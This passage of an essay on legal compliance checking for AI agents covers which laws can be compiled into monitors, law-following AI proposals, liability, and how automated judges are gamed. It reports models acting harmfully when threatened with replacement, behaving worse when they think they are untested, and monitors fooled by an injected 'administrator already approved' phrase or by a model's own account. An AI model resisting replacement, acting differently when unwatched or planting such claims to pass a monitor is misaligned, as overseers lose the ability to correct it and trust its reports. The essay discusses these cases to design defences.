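As with the Prolog versions of tax law, the program's verdicts are provably correct if the language model labels the facts correctly. Alamdari and colleagues add that vague language may be hard to translate into a formula, that a formula can miss much of what a social concept means, and that confidence in the monitor could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

### Which laws can be compiled

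Ray proves that a program limited to allowing or blocking actions can enforce a rule only if every breach happens at a definite step and the program can detect that step from the information it has. Such a program can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because when the agent is about to pay, nothing has gone wrong yet and the confirmation may still come.

Most statutes contain different kinds of rules. The first and third rules in this table are adapted from Ray's examples, and the others come from the GDPR.

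| Rule | What a program needs | Can it be compiled? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nobody more than a set amount per day | A running total and a reliable clock | Yes |
| Send no more advertising to someone who has objected (Article 21) | A current list of objections, and a label for advertising | Mostly |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | A judgment about whether the text contains personal data | Partly |
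| Inform people within one month (Article 14) | The dates of copying and informing | Code can detect a breach, but blocking can't make the company write |
| Inform people within a reasonable period (Article 14) | A judgment about the circumstances | No |
| Respect people's interests when relying on a legitimate interest (Article 6) | A weighing of both sides' interests | No |

Limits, deadlines, lists of forbidden recipients and required statements are good candidates for automated checks, while rules that depend on intent, reasonableness or a balance of interests are poor ones. Rules with exceptions are in between, because the program needs a reliable record of the facts behind each exception.

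A checker with compiled rules doesn't have to retrieve them by similarity, but it will miss any violation of a rule that nobody chose to compile. Lawyers also have to update the rules when the law changes. A company could therefore use compiled rules to block actions and a broader search to look for problems afterward.

### Building obedience into the agent

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose going further by designing agents that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, they argue that governments should require this wherever the stakes are high, especially for agents that work for the state. They call agents that carry out any order "AI henchmen". In one of their scenarios, a president has a team of AI hackers kill a political opponent by steering his campaign bus off a bridge.

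Their best argument is that refusing such an order matters more when punishment afterward is weak, and immunity rules often protect governments from being held to account. A human official might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that is merely loyal has neither motive. They also regard law as a more legitimate constraint than the moral views of AI companies' employees.

Earlier proposals of this kind usually involved writing a few legal rules into a program. O'Keefe and his coauthors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and find the relevant ones. They say models will probably be reliable enough by the time fully capable agents are in wide use, but they don't claim that current models are.

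Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal but doubts the engineering because, she argues, nobody knows how to make an agent keep to any constraint, whether legal or moral. She cites experiments in which 16 leading models, threatened with replacement or given conflicting goals, all did something harmful at least some of the time, and explicit prohibitions only partly prevented it. In another study, 5 of 25 models produced harmful output more readily when they believed they were no longer being tested. An agent could therefore pass a legal examination and still break the law once deployed, which she calls "performative compliance".

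She also sees a dilemma in how an agent should interpret the law. If it follows the letter of the law, it will look for loopholes, but if it follows the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

*Law-Following AI* concedes that agents won't obey the law by default, so the first objection is mainly a reason for external checks. Hernandez Delgado herself recommends such checks, including monitoring after deployment and a benchmark that also counts refusals of lawful requests. The second objection is weaker in the bus scenario, because murder is illegal on any reading of the law. The case for law-following agents is strongest for serious and obvious crimes, where vague terms and borderline facts matter least.

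Obeying minor rules too well could be a problem. The workshop report published by Lawfare compares automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people tend to resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. If software monitored every website for breaches of the GDPR, rules that authorities rarely enforce could have effects legislators never intended. O'Keefe and his coauthors agree that perfect enforcement isn't desirable, but somebody would still have to decide which laws an agent may occasionally break.

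*Superintelligence and Law* raises the more distant worry that if AI agents come to help write and enforce the law, aligning them with it may mean aligning them with rules they have shaped.

### Attaching the law to each action

A third proposal attaches the law to the agent's actions rather than its character. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose putting every agent on a public register that names the people or companies responsible for it. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal document, which software would evaluate before each action. A "legal context clause" in the document would bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to that action on that day.

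Their main reason is that the existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. Courts can answer these questions, but only long after the event. A record made at the time would preserve the evidence.

Someone or something has to determine which law applies to each action, and retrieval and applicability matching make their mistakes in that task. Writing the result into a legal document might make it look more certain without making it more accurate. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. The register is easier to defend because naming a responsible company doesn't require a legal judgment about every action.

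### Who answers for a wrong verdict

If the checker approved the Lyon emails and the French data protection authority later fined the company, the company could hardly blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statements. The checker's approval might help show that the company had taken some care, but compliance with Article 14 doesn't depend on that.

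The checker's vendor could also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Because the ruling came at an early stage and the case is about discrimination, it only suggests that a checker's vendor might have to defend itself in court.

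Measured error rates affect how a company can defend itself after an agent causes harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, so deployers can't use it as an excuse. The same reasoning could apply to a company that knows its checker will miss 36% of violations. Flags that nobody reads may be worse, because a court could ask why the company ignored a warning about the act that caused the harm.

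Having no monitoring is also risky. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

People who are wrongly flagged also need a remedy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, showed how much harm wrong verdicts can do when a government acts on them at scale. A checker should therefore save the description it used, the provisions it considered, its answer on each condition and the model version, so that people can contest the result. Before anyone is fined, dismissed or refused a service because of a flag, a person with the authority to overrule it should examine the evidence.

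### Writing for an automated judge

Once companies know that a language model will read their records, they have a reason to tailor those records to it. The Lyon company could instruct its agent to begin each log with "All recipients have consented to this message". This sentence is easy to add, and the trace contains no evidence against it.

Ray's experiments suggest that a claim of prior approval could make models miss malicious tasks. He took 35 malicious tasks, added only a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, and gave them to 11 models. Eight of the models missed significantly more of the tasks than they did without the phrase, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points.

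A judge can resist this only if it takes into account who made a statement. In another test, Ray used 123 pairs of identical actions. In one version of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted text that the agent had read. A small model rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 56% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. A somewhat larger model did so in 97%.

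A checker can be misled even when nobody intends to deceive it. If a company rewrites its documentation until the checker approves it, the wording will improve even if the company's conduct doesn't. An agent trained to satisfy the checker could also learn to describe its actions better without acting better, and the Mythos 5 case showed that a model's own account of its situation can mislead a monitor.

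The best defence is to take facts from records that the company's agent can't write. The checker should look up consent in the customer database and treat any statement about consent in the log as an unverified claim. Developers can also run the same case with and without a reassuring sentence, and reject any judge whose verdict changes. Auditors should compare a random sample of descriptions with the raw traces, including cases the checker approved, because a company that has learned how to pass the check won't be flagged.
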